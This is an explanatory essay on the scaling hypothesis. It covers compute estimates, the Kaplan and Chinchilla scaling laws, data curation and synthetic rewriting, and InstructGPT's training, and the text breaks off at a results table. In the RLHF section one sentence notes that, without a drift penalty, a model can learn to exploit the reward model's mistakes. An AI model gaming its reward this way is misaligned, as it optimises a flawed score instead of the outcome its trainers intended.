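# What counts as "just scaling" when data curation, post-training and inference compute drive AI gains

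## What "just scaling" meant at first, and four readings of it

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that AI systems grow more capable mainly because developers use simple methods with more computation, more data and larger models. It drew wide attention in 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. GPT-3 was more than ten times larger than any network before it, and it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. The essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, took this as a sign that size alone was producing abilities that most researchers expected to require new methods. Since 2022 developers have also improved their models by selecting better text, training the finished model further on human feedback and on problems with checkable answers, and letting it reason at length before it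 replies. People who accept this account still disagree about whether these newer improvements count as scaling.

Figures that OpenAI published in 2026 illustrate the disagreement. They concern pretraining, the first and usually largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Pretraining loss is the model's average error in predicting text held back from training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that this loss differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. He concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. The small difference may partly reflect how the loss was measured, since OpenAI changed how it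 splits text into tokens during those years and admits that the held-back sample is small. If the figures are accurate, though, OpenAI's models improved a great deal while their pretraining barely changed.

One camp calls that scaling in a new place. An essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl, summarised by Willison (2024), said that the dominant story had moved from "model scaling" to "inference scaling" by December 2024. The other camp sees a new idea that somebody had to come up with. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, made a version of this point in a discussion published by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. As 张 reported in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"), he compared AI progress to Moore's law, a smooth curve that rests on countless separate breakthroughs.

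### Parameters, tokens and compute

A model's parameters, N, are the adjustable numbers that training sets. Its training tokens, D, are the pieces of text it processes along the way. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, and researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the Transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and its successors, a short estimate ties the three together:

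C ≈ 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gets the 6 by counting operations. When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the pass takes 2N operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations and adds 4N. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so the estimate gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Gwern cites 3,640 petaflop/s-days for the same run, which is almost exactly the same amount. The estimate leaves out some computation that grows with the length of text the model has in view. This was small for the 1,024-token windows of 2020 but can become large for very long windows.

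Developers now spend compute in three places. Pretraining produces the base model. Post-training covers all later changes to the parameters: fine-tuning on examples of instructions being followed, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, which trains the model against a reward learned from people's preferences), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR, which uses tasks whose answers a program can check). Inference compute is what the model uses when it answers. For a model with N parameters, inference takes roughly 2N FLOP for every token read or written, and pretraining takes 6N per token, so a model must handle three times as many tokens in use as it saw in pretraining before inference compute equals pretraining compute. When people spoke of scaling compute in 2020, they meant pretraining compute, the only kind that 6ND measures.

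### The loss formula

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss, or some other score, from the amount of an input. For pretraining compute the common form, which liujch1998 (2025) explains in *wall of scaling*, is

L(C) = A / C^α + E

A and α are constants that researchers fit to a family of models. E is the irreducible loss, which remains even for a perfect predictor because text is partly unpredictable. Only the first term, the reducible loss, depends on compute. With α = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies it by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase removes about 11% of what remains. Halving the reducible loss takes about a million (2^20) times the compute.

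It is still unclear why loss should follow a power law, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) stresses. The formula is an empirical description that has held over many orders of magnitude, and extrapolating it assumes that it will continue to hold.

Loss also matters only as a proxy for capability. Within one family of models, liujch1998 writes, accuracy on a task usually follows an S-shaped curve as loss falls: it stays low, climbs steeply over a narrow range of loss, then levels off. If the steep part lay below E, no amount of pretraining compute would reach it, but it lay well above E on every task liujch1998 had studied. The hypothesis therefore has two links, from compute to loss and from loss to capability, and a person can accept the first and reject the second. The sceptical essay *larger language models may disappoint you* began its summary of the enthusiasts' case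 with the premise that loss will keep falling. It predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not.

### What the first scaling studies varied

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (not counting the tables that encode the vocabulary) on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also varied the networks' depth, width, context length and batch size. Loss tracked parameter count (N), dataset size (D) and compute (C) closely and hardly depended on the network's shape. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly. The technical sense of "scale" comes from this paper, where the word means those three quantities.

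What the experiments held fixed matters just as much for the later argument. The main results all come from Transformers trained on one dataset, WebText2, nearly always with the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the training adjustments over a run). WebText2 contained only pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three points of "karma", a rough sign that somebody found the page worth reading. Human judgement about text therefore shaped the training data from the start, but because this selection never varied, the exponents could not measure its effect.

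"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded from its fits that a developer with more compute (C) should spend most of it on model size (N), which would grow as C^0.73, while training data (D) would grow only as C^0.27. Other laboratories took the same approach, and several models of between 175 and 530 billion parameters were each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Then Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and got a different answer. They matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. The earlier study had read off losses partway through a long schedule, where they are higher than the losses of a model whose schedule ends at that point, and this made training on fewer tokens look less effective than it was.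 The error helped to tilt the advice towards size. Their own formula separates the two inputs:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite training. Substituting D = C/(6N) and minimizing loss over N gives the best split of a compute budget C. At that point αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, so one per cent more parameters would help as much as one per cent more tokens. The best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, parameters and tokens should both grow as about the square root of compute, so a tenfold budget buys about 3.2 times as many of each. Three methods of estimating the exponent for N gave 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46.

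The new formula also changes the worked example. Kaplan and colleagues' formula had no E, so their compute exponent of 0.05 and the resulting 11% reduction applied to the entire loss, though they knew the curve must flatten somewhere. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses α and β of about 0.35. Under the best split, those values imply a compute exponent of 0.175, so ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. This exponent is larger, but it applies only to the part of the loss above E. An exponent therefore can't show whether returns are poor or good unless the reader knows which formula it belongs to.

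Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. The comparison is imperfect because the team also changed the optimiser, the tokenizer and the mix of text, and had only this one pair of models at full size. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports that equal growth of parameters and tokens has held up elsewhere. It also cites a finding that higher-quality text lowers the best ratio of tokens to parameters, an effect the Chinchilla law does not capture because it has no variable for quality.

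Chinchilla was a better model for the same number of FLOP, mostly because of a discovery about how to divide them. Such gains are usually expressed as a compute multiplier. If an old method needs 3 × 10^22 FLOP to reach a result that a new method reaches with 10^22, the new method's multiplier is 3. Effective compute is physical compute times the multiplier, so 10^24 FLOP spent on the new method counts as 3 × 10^24. The multiplier can change with the size of the run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one technique's multiplier is 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. Effective compute is convenient for forecasters but misleading in a dispute about whether ideas matter, because it counts the gain from an idea as if it came from more hardware.

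### Four readings

In 2020 Gwern used "just" admiringly to describe the scaling hypothesis, which holds that intelligence is "just" simple units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at enormous scale. Two years later, in *scaling hypothesis revisited*, Gwern mocked critics who now found it obvious that larger models do better and dismissed it all as "just" engineering. People have meant at least four different things by "just scaling", and the same result can support one of them and count against another.

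On the **fixed-recipe reading**, "just scaling" means running the same method with more parameters, data and compute. Kaplan and colleagues measured scaling in this sense. It is also close to what Gwern calls the strong scaling hypothesis, which says that once researchers have a scalable architecture, they can simply train ever larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will follow. Two observations would count against this reading. First, loss could be higher than smaller runs predict. In *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, Gwern accepts only this sense of "diminishing returns" as bad news, since every power law has diminishing returns in the ordinary sense. Second, loss could match the prediction while most of the improvement came from changes to the recipe. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 looks like the second case, in which the old curve still holds but does not explain most of the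 improvement over those three years.

The **any-input reading** is much broader. It counts predictable gains from more of any measurable input as scaling. In a similar spirit, liujch1998 argues that even if compute grows exponentially, pretraining loss falls by less each year, so researchers should look for "new ways of scaling", such as reinforcement learning or inference compute. Lu (2026) gives a more theoretical defence in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, treating the compute in the classical law as an abstract quantity of "logical compute", separate from how efficiently hardware and software deliver it. Lu argues that this abstraction is why the law still applies when the methods change.

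Some input has nearly always gone up when a model has improved, so the claim is worth testing only if its proponents name the input and unit in advance, fit a curve to small runs and use it to predict a larger one. Erratic results would then count against the claim, as would a curve that flattens well below the task's ceiling. Parallel agents, many copies of a model working on one problem, may be such a case. Naam finds in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that their gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may saturate, though he grants that the experiments are few. Shrinking gains alone would be weak evidence against the claim, since pretraining has them too.

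On the **elicitation reading**, scaled pretraining gives a model its capabilities, and later techniques only elicit them, meaning they get the model to show what it can already do. The background is what Gwern calls the pretraining thesis, which holds that human writing depends on logic, causality and memory, so a model that predicts it well enough must capture them. The model first learns letter frequencies and spelling, then which words belong together, and much later how to keep track of facts such as a character's death ten sentences earlier. The late steps barely reduce the average loss. For example, a model that always chose the right gendered pronoun would gain less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guessed. If this argument is right, a small drop in loss can reflect a large gain in understanding, and a base model may have many capabilities it does not readily show.

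Gwern admits that the thesis had always felt to him like a magic trick. Perhaps a model with low enough loss must be intelligent, but the argument doesn't guarantee that a real network will reach that loss with the text and compute that exist. GPT-3 persuaded him that it would have worked all along. Evidence against the elicitation reading would be tasks that a post-trained model solves but its base model fails under any prompt, even over a very large number of attempts. OpenAI's figures make this reading harder to defend. If GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had base models of about equal quality, either most of the later system's abilities were already present but unused in the earlier one, or pretraining loss is a poor measure of a base model's latent abilities.

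In the discussion that 张 reports, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said that mid-training already takes a model 80% of the way to the finished version. Mid-training comes before the final reinforcement learning and trains the model on large amounts of synthetic reasoning text. Reinforcement learning may therefore add less than it seems to. But the gain would then come from specially made reasoning text, and whether the elicitation reading still holds depends on whether mid-training counts as pretraining.

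The **general-method reading** comes from Sutton (2019). *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay on seventy years of AI research, argues that methods that exploit compute beat methods that build in human knowledge. Sutton describes the same sequence in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own understanding into a system, which helps for a while, but progress levels off and an approach based on search or learning overtakes it as computation gets cheaper. This reading leaves room for new ideas. Learning by self-play was once new, and Sutton counts it among the winning methods because it gave a program a way to use more computation. Gwern attributes to the DeepMind of 2020 a "weak scaling hypothesis", in which researchers must find the right algorithms piece by piece and can then enlarge each one. That directly contradicts the fixed-recipe reading. Whether it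 fits Sutton's view depends on how much the pieces rely on the designers' own ideas about how the mind works.

A system whose hand-built knowledge kept or widened its lead as compute grew would count against this reading. A lead of a year or two would not be enough, because Sutton concedes that such knowledge helps in the short term. His essay is less help when the knowledge arrives through the training data. He wants agents that can discover as people do, rather than agents that contain what people have discovered, and a model trained on human writing contains a lot of what people have discovered. Still, reinforcement learning is learning, and long reasoning before an answer at least resembles search. By his standard the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 looks like a success for scaling, even though on the fixed-recipe reading it is the clearest counterexample.

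## Better training text: from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb

The first scaling studies held the training text fixed, but developers have since changed it as much as anything else in pretraining. In 2019 a typical open corpus was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had upvoted. By 2025 open corpora such as UltraFineWeb drew on scrapes of the whole web and used a trained classifier to pick the pages most likely to improve a model. If a developer trains the same network on the same number of tokens from each corpus, the compute is also the same, but the model trained on UltraFineWeb does better on most tests.

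### From web page to training token

Most pipelines start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A program first extracts the readable text from each page's code. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) provides a shared test bed for the steps that follow. Its pool of extracted text from before 2023 holds 240 trillion tokens.

Much of the text on the web is repeated, so another program removes duplicates and near-duplicates. In *InfoLaw* (2026), this step cut 15 trillion English tokens to 3.7 trillion.

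Simple rules then remove pages that don't look like prose. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied some of the DataComp-LM rules separately to a sample of the DataComp-LM pool. The English-language filter left 28.2% of the tokens. A filter against pages that repeat the same lines or phrases left 45.3%, and a rule that a page must contain at least two very common English words, such as "the" or "with", left 50.4%. The full set of rules left 13%.

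The next step is a quality classifier, a small model that scores every page so that the developer can keep the best. Li and colleagues trained theirs with explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and a collection of instructions with answers as good examples, and ordinary web pages that had passed the rules as bad ones. After deduplication and this classifier, 2.1% of the original tokens remained.

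Developers also decide how to mix sources, such as how much code or scientific writing to include. They set the proportions by hand or fit them to the results of small experiments. Finally, a language model may rewrite part of the text. The Nemotron-CC corpus contains one rephrased version of its worst pages and five versions, in different styles, of its best. About 1.9 trillion of its 6.3 trillion tokens are synthetic.

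People set the thresholds, write the word lists and draft the rewriting prompts, but their biggest judgement is which text counts as good. Li and colleagues chose their examples of good text by trying candidates and testing the resulting models on benchmarks, so the benchmarks defined quality indirectly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), from researchers at Apple, introduces BETR, a method that uses benchmarks directly to select text. It ranks a sample of web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions, then trains a classifier to extend the ranking to the whole pool. BETR had a compute multiplier of 4.7 over unfiltered text and about 2 over the DataComp-LM classifier when it targeted ten standard benchmarks.

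The gain varied by test. On one pool, the multiplier over no filtering was 10.4 for a set of school science questions but only 1.8 for Winogrande, a test of language understanding. On 39 other benchmarks, the model averaged 44.2%, below the 46.3% averaged by the model trained on DataComp-LM's selection. A proof, a poem and a news report have no obvious common ranking, so the choice of tests determines how they are ranked.

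### How much of the progress came from data

Forecasters usually divide AI progress into more compute and "algorithmic progress", which is whatever compute doesn't explain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argued that most of this remainder comes from better data. His main example is Qwen3, an open model that has almost the same architecture and training setup as the older open model Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's larger and better-targeted training sets, which included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, whereas Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages. He adds that Llama 2 could probably answer more questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that.

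Millidge based his case on experience in the field and admitted that it was "theoretically just vibes". He allowed exceptions, above all the switch to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but noted that even this depended on data. He also proposed testing an old and a new training recipe on both an old and a new corpus, with the same compute, to see where the gain comes from.

Patel and Han ran a small version of that test in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one open model recipe, from GPT-2 to the Allen Institute's OLMo-2, and one public corpus, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. Each recipe included the architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule. They trained combinations of recipe and corpus at five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, varying model size at each budget to find the best split between parameters and tokens. Every run used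 the same tokenizer and context length.

Patel and Han scored models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, rather than by loss, because some corpora are easier to predict than others. They calculated compute multipliers from the compute needed to reach equal scores. At 10^19 FLOP, the multiplier from 2019 to 2025 was 12.0 for data and 3.7 for model recipes.

They also tested whether the gains from better recipes and better corpora depended on each other. At 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, they trained each of the 49 pairs of recipe and corpus once, then fitted a formula that adds one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus. The formula explained 88% of the variance in scores. The remaining 12% includes both interactions and noise, so a new corpus seems to raise scores by a similar number of points for old and new recipes.

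The gains look less independent when measured in compute. If they were independent, the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 times would multiply to 44. But when Patel and Han measured the newest recipe and corpus together, they found a gain of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to only about 15 times over six years. The newer recipe apparently saved little more compute at this scale once the 2025 corpus was used. Equal improvements in score need not save equal amounts of compute, and newer recipes may help less at the small budgets where good data is already enough to reach the old score.

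The authors acknowledge limits to their results. Their largest run used about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. Small models have little capacity, so junk may hurt them more than it hurts large ones, and the data advantage could shrink with scale. Another benchmark could also have changed the ranking, because OLMES favours certain text. The Pile, a 2020 corpus that includes medical papers, patents and computer code, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because these help little with everyday multiple-choice questions in English.

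According to Patel and Han, much model research also made large runs possible, by keeping training stable or by fitting longer texts and more parameters into memory. A 10^19 FLOP experiment doesn't need that help, so it doesn't measure the benefit. It also uses little enough text that OpenWebText can supply it without repetition. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 FLOP is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would have required 33 passes through OpenWebText. A larger experiment might therefore find less value in careful selection and more in the size of the new corpora.

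DataComp-LM tested filtering at a more realistic size, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens of filtered text. Averaged over 53 language tasks, the model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which had used 6.6 times as much compute. Better data does not explain all of that factor, because Meta had trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, far beyond the Chinchilla ratio, to get a small model that takes less compute to run, and those extra tokens bring diminishing returns. The BETR experiments better isolate the effect of filtering. On the DataComp-LM pool, BETR's multiplier was 4.7 over no filter and 1.8 over the DataComp-LM classifier, which implies a multiplier of roughly 2.6 for the classifier over no filter.

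Anson Ho of Epoch AI took up Millidge's argument in a February 2026 essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho agreed that data explains a good deal of the progress and thought synthetic text was the strongest part of the argument. But some studies that tried to leave out distilled models and synthetic data had still measured very fast progress, so he was not convinced that better data had a large enough effect to explain it. He also considered scale-dependent improvement, in which a few older changes of method save more and more compute as training runs grow. Neither explanation accounts for all the progress. For example, models had improved over the previous year with little growth in training compute, which Ho thought better data explained more easily.

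Part of this dispute is about measurement. By one well-known estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but gains from matching training text to benchmarks may hardly show up in a figure based on loss. The dispute is also about classification. A better method for generating training text is an algorithm whose output is data, so its gains could be counted under either algorithms or data.

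### Strict filters and repeated text

The theoretical case for choosing data carefully predates these pipelines. Sorscher and colleagues argued in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) that error need not follow a power law in dataset size if a developer can rank the examples and discard the least useful first. They showed that error could in theory fall exponentially, with each equal addition of data, rather than each tenfold increase, cutting it by the same proportion. Their image classifiers beat the power law on three standard datasets.

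All of this depends on how well the examples are ranked. A reply, *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), argues that methods that score examples one by one fail when they keep 30% of the data or less. That is the range where the largest gains should appear. Text pipelines keep far less than 30% and still help, but they start from raw web pages, which contain a much larger share of worthless data than a curated image set does.

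Strict filtering can also leave too little text for training. If a pool holds U tokens, a filter keeps a share f, and training needs D tokens, the model must pass over the remaining text D/(fU) times. Nemotron-CC has 6.3 trillion tokens, and production models now commonly train on 15 trillion or more.

| Share of the pool kept | Distinct tokens | Passes in a run of 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
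| 3% | 0.19 trillion | 79 |
| 10% | 0.63 trillion | 24 |
| 30% | 1.89 trillion | 8 |
| 100% | 6.3 trillion | 2.4 |

A model learns less from each further pass over the same text. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang et al., 2025) cites a finding that developers can repeat text about four times before it becomes clearly worse than new text. To stay within four passes in this example, a filter would have to keep about 60% of the pool. Past four passes, the developer has to choose between repeating good pages again and adding mediocre pages that the model hasn't seen.

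*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal et al., 2024) reports this trade-off in models trained on captioned images. At low compute, a filter that kept about 10% of the pool worked best. Its advantage shrank as compute increased, and unfiltered data gave better results once the model had seen each remaining example about 32 times.

For text, the best filter loosens even before any repetition. The BETR experiments compared filters that kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of tokens, and fitted the best share, in per cent, as

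F = 4 × 10^(−5) × C^0.25

Ten times the compute therefore raises the best share by a factor of about 1.8. Among the shares tested, 3% was best at 10^20 FLOP and 30% at 10^23. Small models seem to need a narrow selection of text, while larger ones can learn from text that is noisier but more varied. The best share rose much more slowly when model size stayed fixed and only the number of tokens grew, which is closer to how developers train small models for heavy use.

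Mohri and colleagues asked whether a developer with enough compute should filter at all. They trained models of various sizes on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, continuing until the loss stopped improving or their budget ran out. At 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered sample seemed unlikely to catch up with those trained on most of the filtered versions. At 330 million parameters and above, models trained on the unfiltered sample did better than those trained on any filtered version, given enough passes over the data. Large models also improved when the team added pages with their words shuffled into random order, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

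The compute needed for unfiltered text to overtake filtered text rises quickly as the pool grows. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text pulled ahead after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three passes with 2 billion tokens and ten with 10 billion. Extrapolating to the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that raw Common Crawl would overtake the rule-filtered version at about 10^30 FLOP. By their estimate, today's largest pretraining runs use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 2,000 times less, so filtering still helps at current scales. The 10^30 figure is a very long extrapolation from pools of at most 10 billion tokens. It also concerns loss on held-out text, and filters often improve benchmark scores more than they improve loss.

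### Turning compute into text

When good text is scarce, a developer can use compute to generate more. The older way to do this is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of BERT, an early language model, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of its training compute. Training DistilBERT took so little compute only because BERT had already been trained.

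Microsoft's Phi models, first released in 2023, applied the idea to pretraining text. They were small and learned partly from textbook-style lessons and exercises written by a larger model. Millidge and Ho both use them as an example of how much a model of a given size can improve with better data. Since the larger model's knowledge came from its own pretraining, the Phi results also raised the question of whether synthetic text can do more than pass that knowledge on.

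Recent work mostly uses rewriting, where a model restates an existing page in a new style. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), based on more than a thousand trained models, reports that a mix of one-third rephrased and two-thirds natural web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than natural text alone at larger data budgets. Rephrased text alone was no faster than natural text. Mixtures that included textbooks written entirely by a model showed signs of "model collapse", the degradation that can occur when models train on other models' output.

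Using a larger rewriter helps only up to a point. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), the quality of the synthetic text rose as the rewriter grew from 1 to 3 billion parameters and began to level off at 8 billion. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) likewise reports gains that eventually stop growing with the generator's ability but increase with the size of the student. These results suggest that rewriting does more than transfer knowledge, because otherwise better rewriters should keep producing better students.

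None of this shows whether the method is worth its cost. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, charged the rewriting to the training budget. If N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriter and R the share of training tokens that are rewrites, the total is

C = 6ND + 4N_r RD

The second term has a factor of 4 because the rewriter uses the usual 2N_r FLOP per token to read and the same again to write. If the rewriter is as large as the new model and rewrites everything, it increases training compute by two-thirds. A rewriter with 1.7 billion parameters that supplies 32% of the text for a 22-billion-parameter model adds less than 2%. Rewriting adds proportionally less compute as the trained model grows. Roberts and colleagues found that the best share of rewrites on a broad set of text rose from under 10% at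 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22 FLOP.

They had fitted the law to runs of at most 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The 22-billion-parameter model used 33 times as much compute, and its loss came within 1.1% of the forecast. It also beat its rewriter on 10 of 16 kinds of text, after about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. On average over all 16 it was still slightly behind, at 0.983 bits per byte against 0.972, while a model trained on natural text alone managed 1.061. (Bits per byte measures prediction error, so lower is better.)

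Some of the benefit was clearly distillation. For code and mathematics, the best share of rewrites rose to 100%, because the rewriter had been trained on much better code and mathematics than the natural corpus contained. A second experiment removed most of that advantage. Roberts and colleagues used only 5 billion natural tokens, pretrained a rewriter on them and trained it to rewrite using 1,000 examples from a stronger model. The new model was the same size as the rewriter but trained for longer. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, natural text plus rewrites beat the best run on natural text alone, which began to overfit after about three passes. A model can evidently learn more from a page when the same content appears in several forms. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with another method that avoids a stronger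 teacher.

Rewriting still substitutes compute for new text, and it has limits. Rewrites helped less when the starting corpus was DataComp-LM's, and on question answering, natural text alone remained better until the budget exceeded six passes over the data. The experiments tested only four styles of rewriting, and they don't show how much further rewriting can extend a fixed stock of human writing at the scale of the largest runs.

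### Whether a scaling law can count quality

In the Chinchilla law, D counts every token equally and, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out, assumes that each one is new. For repetition there is a reasonable repair. Researchers replace D with "effective data", the number of new tokens that would have been worth as much as the repeated ones. Roberts and colleagues instead add a penalty that starts when natural text repeats. With T distinct natural tokens, it is proportional to

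(1 − R)^s × ((1 − R)D/T − 1)

where s is a fitted constant and the last bracket counts the passes after the first. In the earlier example of 24 passes, rewriting 32% of the training text would bring the passes over the natural pages down to about 16.

Quality is harder to express in this way. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) add a number Q for data quality to the Chinchilla law and find that loss changes predictably with it. But they varied Q by adding known amounts of noise to the text, and web pages don't differ along a single scale from clean to corrupted as noisy text does. BETR's multiplier differed almost sixfold between benchmarks on the same pool, so Q would need a separate value for each task. Q would also have to change with compute, since unfiltered text went from the worst choice to the best as compute grew in Mohri and colleagues' experiment.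 *InfoLaw* reports that conventional scaling laws work well on unrepeated data but become unreliable when good pages appear more often than others.

The share of rewrites supports the any-input reading because it has a unit, and a curve fitted to small runs predicted the result of a much larger one. "Quality" in general has no unit that researchers can fix before training, so any improvement in the text could count as more of it. The evidence gives less support to the fixed-recipe reading, because Patel and Han's factor of 12 came from changing something that the original formula leaves out.

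Mohri and colleagues named their paper after Sutton's essay, and their results follow the pattern he described. Filters that people design help at first but lose to plain learning as compute grows. Millidge compared the newer, purpose-made data, in which paid experts write out their reasoning for models to copy, to the expert systems of earlier decades, whose builders wrote human knowledge into programs by hand. Sutton's argument would predict that the advantage of this data fades too, but nobody has yet measured at what compute budget it would.

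## InstructGPT and whether fine-tuning adds capability

A base model continues text, and the most likely continuation of a request is often not an answer. Researchers at OpenAI asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. It produced three more story assignments, as if it were completing a page of writing exercises. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned in 2022 to follow instructions, wrote the story. The fine-tuning took less than 2% as much compute as pretraining, yet people preferred the outputs of a small tuned model to those of an untuned one with over a hundred times as many parameters. A gain that large from so little compute is hard to attribute to scale. The usual reply, known as the elicitation reading, is that GPT-3 could already write the story and fine-tuning only got it to do so.

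### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Instruction tuning trains a base model on instructions paired with good responses, using the same next-token loss as pretraining. Two early collections, FLAN and T0, consisted of existing academic datasets rephrased as instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) mostly used requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's interface, and followed instruction tuning with RLHF.

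To train InstructGPT, OpenAI first had about 40 contractors write the responses they would want from the model. It then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these responses, which covered roughly 13,000 prompts.

Next came the reward model, a network with 6 billion parameters that reads a prompt x and a response y and outputs a single score, r(x, y). To train it, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains P = K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36. In each pair, y_w is the response that the contractor preferred and y_l is the other. The loss for one prompt is

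loss = −(1/P) × Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where the sum runs over all the pairs, and σ turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, σ(2) is 0.88 and the pair adds a loss of only 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the pair adds 2.13. Training therefore pushes the scores towards the contractors' choices. The finished reward models predicted about 72% of those choices, close to the 73% rate at which the contractors agreed with one another.

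In the last stage the model wrote its own responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the model to maximise

E[r(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ E[log π_RL(z)]

Here π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x, and π_SFT(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, which had learned from demonstrations. The β term penalizes drift from the starting model. With β at 0.02, a response that has become a hundred times more likely loses about 0.09 points of reward. Without the penalty, the model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Contractors gave poor ratings to models trained with β at 0 and to those trained with β at 2, which is strong enough to prevent most useful change.

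The final term rewards ordinary prediction of pretraining text, z. Ouyang and colleagues added it because reinforcement learning alone had damaged some of the model's abilities. The largest model's score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, fell from 69.8 to 52.0 with only the first two terms, but was 69.9 with all three. In a smaller model, raising β a hundredfold did not repair this kind of damage.

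InstructGPT's fine-tuning took little compute. For the model with 175 billion parameters, training on demonstrations used 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning used 60, which are 0.13% and 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. By the 6ND estimate, training the reward model on comparisons would have added only about 0.25 petaflop/s-days, even if every prompt had come with nine responses of the maximum length.

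### Preference and capability

The contractors preferred the responses of the tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors chose InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

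The small model's win is equivalent to increasing parameters about 135-fold, but this gain disappears on academic tests. The scores below come from the same paper and were measured with a few worked examples in each prompt.

| Test | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
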